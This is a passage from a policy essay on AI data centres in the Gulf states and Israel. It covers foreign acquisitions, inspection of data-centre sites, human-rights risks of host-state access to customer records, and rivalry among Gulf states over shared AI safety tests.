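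Specialising suits Israel best, but the advice comes after Israel let Nvidia buy Mellanox. Chatham House calls Google's similar purchase of the British company DeepMind a strategic loss and wants governments to be able to block such sales. The Mellanox sale brought Israel investment and thousands of jobs, so it was not obviously a mistake, but it put Israel's strongest position in frontier AI under foreign control.

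### Sovereignty, human rights and rivalry

A Gulf state that wants independent testing cannot easily refuse independent inspectors, though its officials could object that American conditions turn their data centres into American outposts. Al Bannai says that a country which cannot control a model's weights is "a hostage" to its supplier, and outside inspectors might look like one more form of control. In return for admitting them, the state could ask, for example, to see the test results of every model that runs on its territory. This would give its regulators information they now lack and place little burden on the developer.

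The human rights objection is harder to answer. INSS expects Gulf governments to use Western dependence on their data centres to deflect criticism, and reports growing concern that these governments could use AI models and data for repression. Israel's use of AI in Gaza raises similar questions about a democracy. Some security measures could make repression easier, since the customer records that expose a Chinese front company would also identify an Emirati dissident who rents a server.

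Supporters of cooperation can argue that these states will buy AI anyway, and that audited sites are better than unaudited ones. The second claim is true only if the audits cover abuse by the host state as well as theft by China. Officials negotiating chip deals have little reason to add this requirement, so legislators or developers would have to insist on it. Developers could at least keep customer records where the host state cannot access them and publish how many government requests they receive for those records.

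Rivalry is a practical obstacle to any regional arrangement. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar compete for the same tenants and engineers, and they have backed different sides in regional conflicts. Saudi Arabia has no diplomatic relations with Israel. None of these states would willingly show its neighbours where its computers are, but each could instead report separately to an outside body, as rival states already do with their nuclear sites.

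Competition among the Gulf states also weakens their bargaining position as hosts. A developer that dislikes a rule in Abu Dhabi can seek a better offer in Riyadh, which shortens the time it needs to replace a site. Yasir Atalan of the CSIS Futures Lab told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf states should treat their AI investments as a shared regional project. If they agreed on one set of safety tests for every large site, a developer could no longer avoid the tests by moving to another Gulf state. It could still go to France or Texas, so the tests would have to be cheap enough that moving was not worthwhile.
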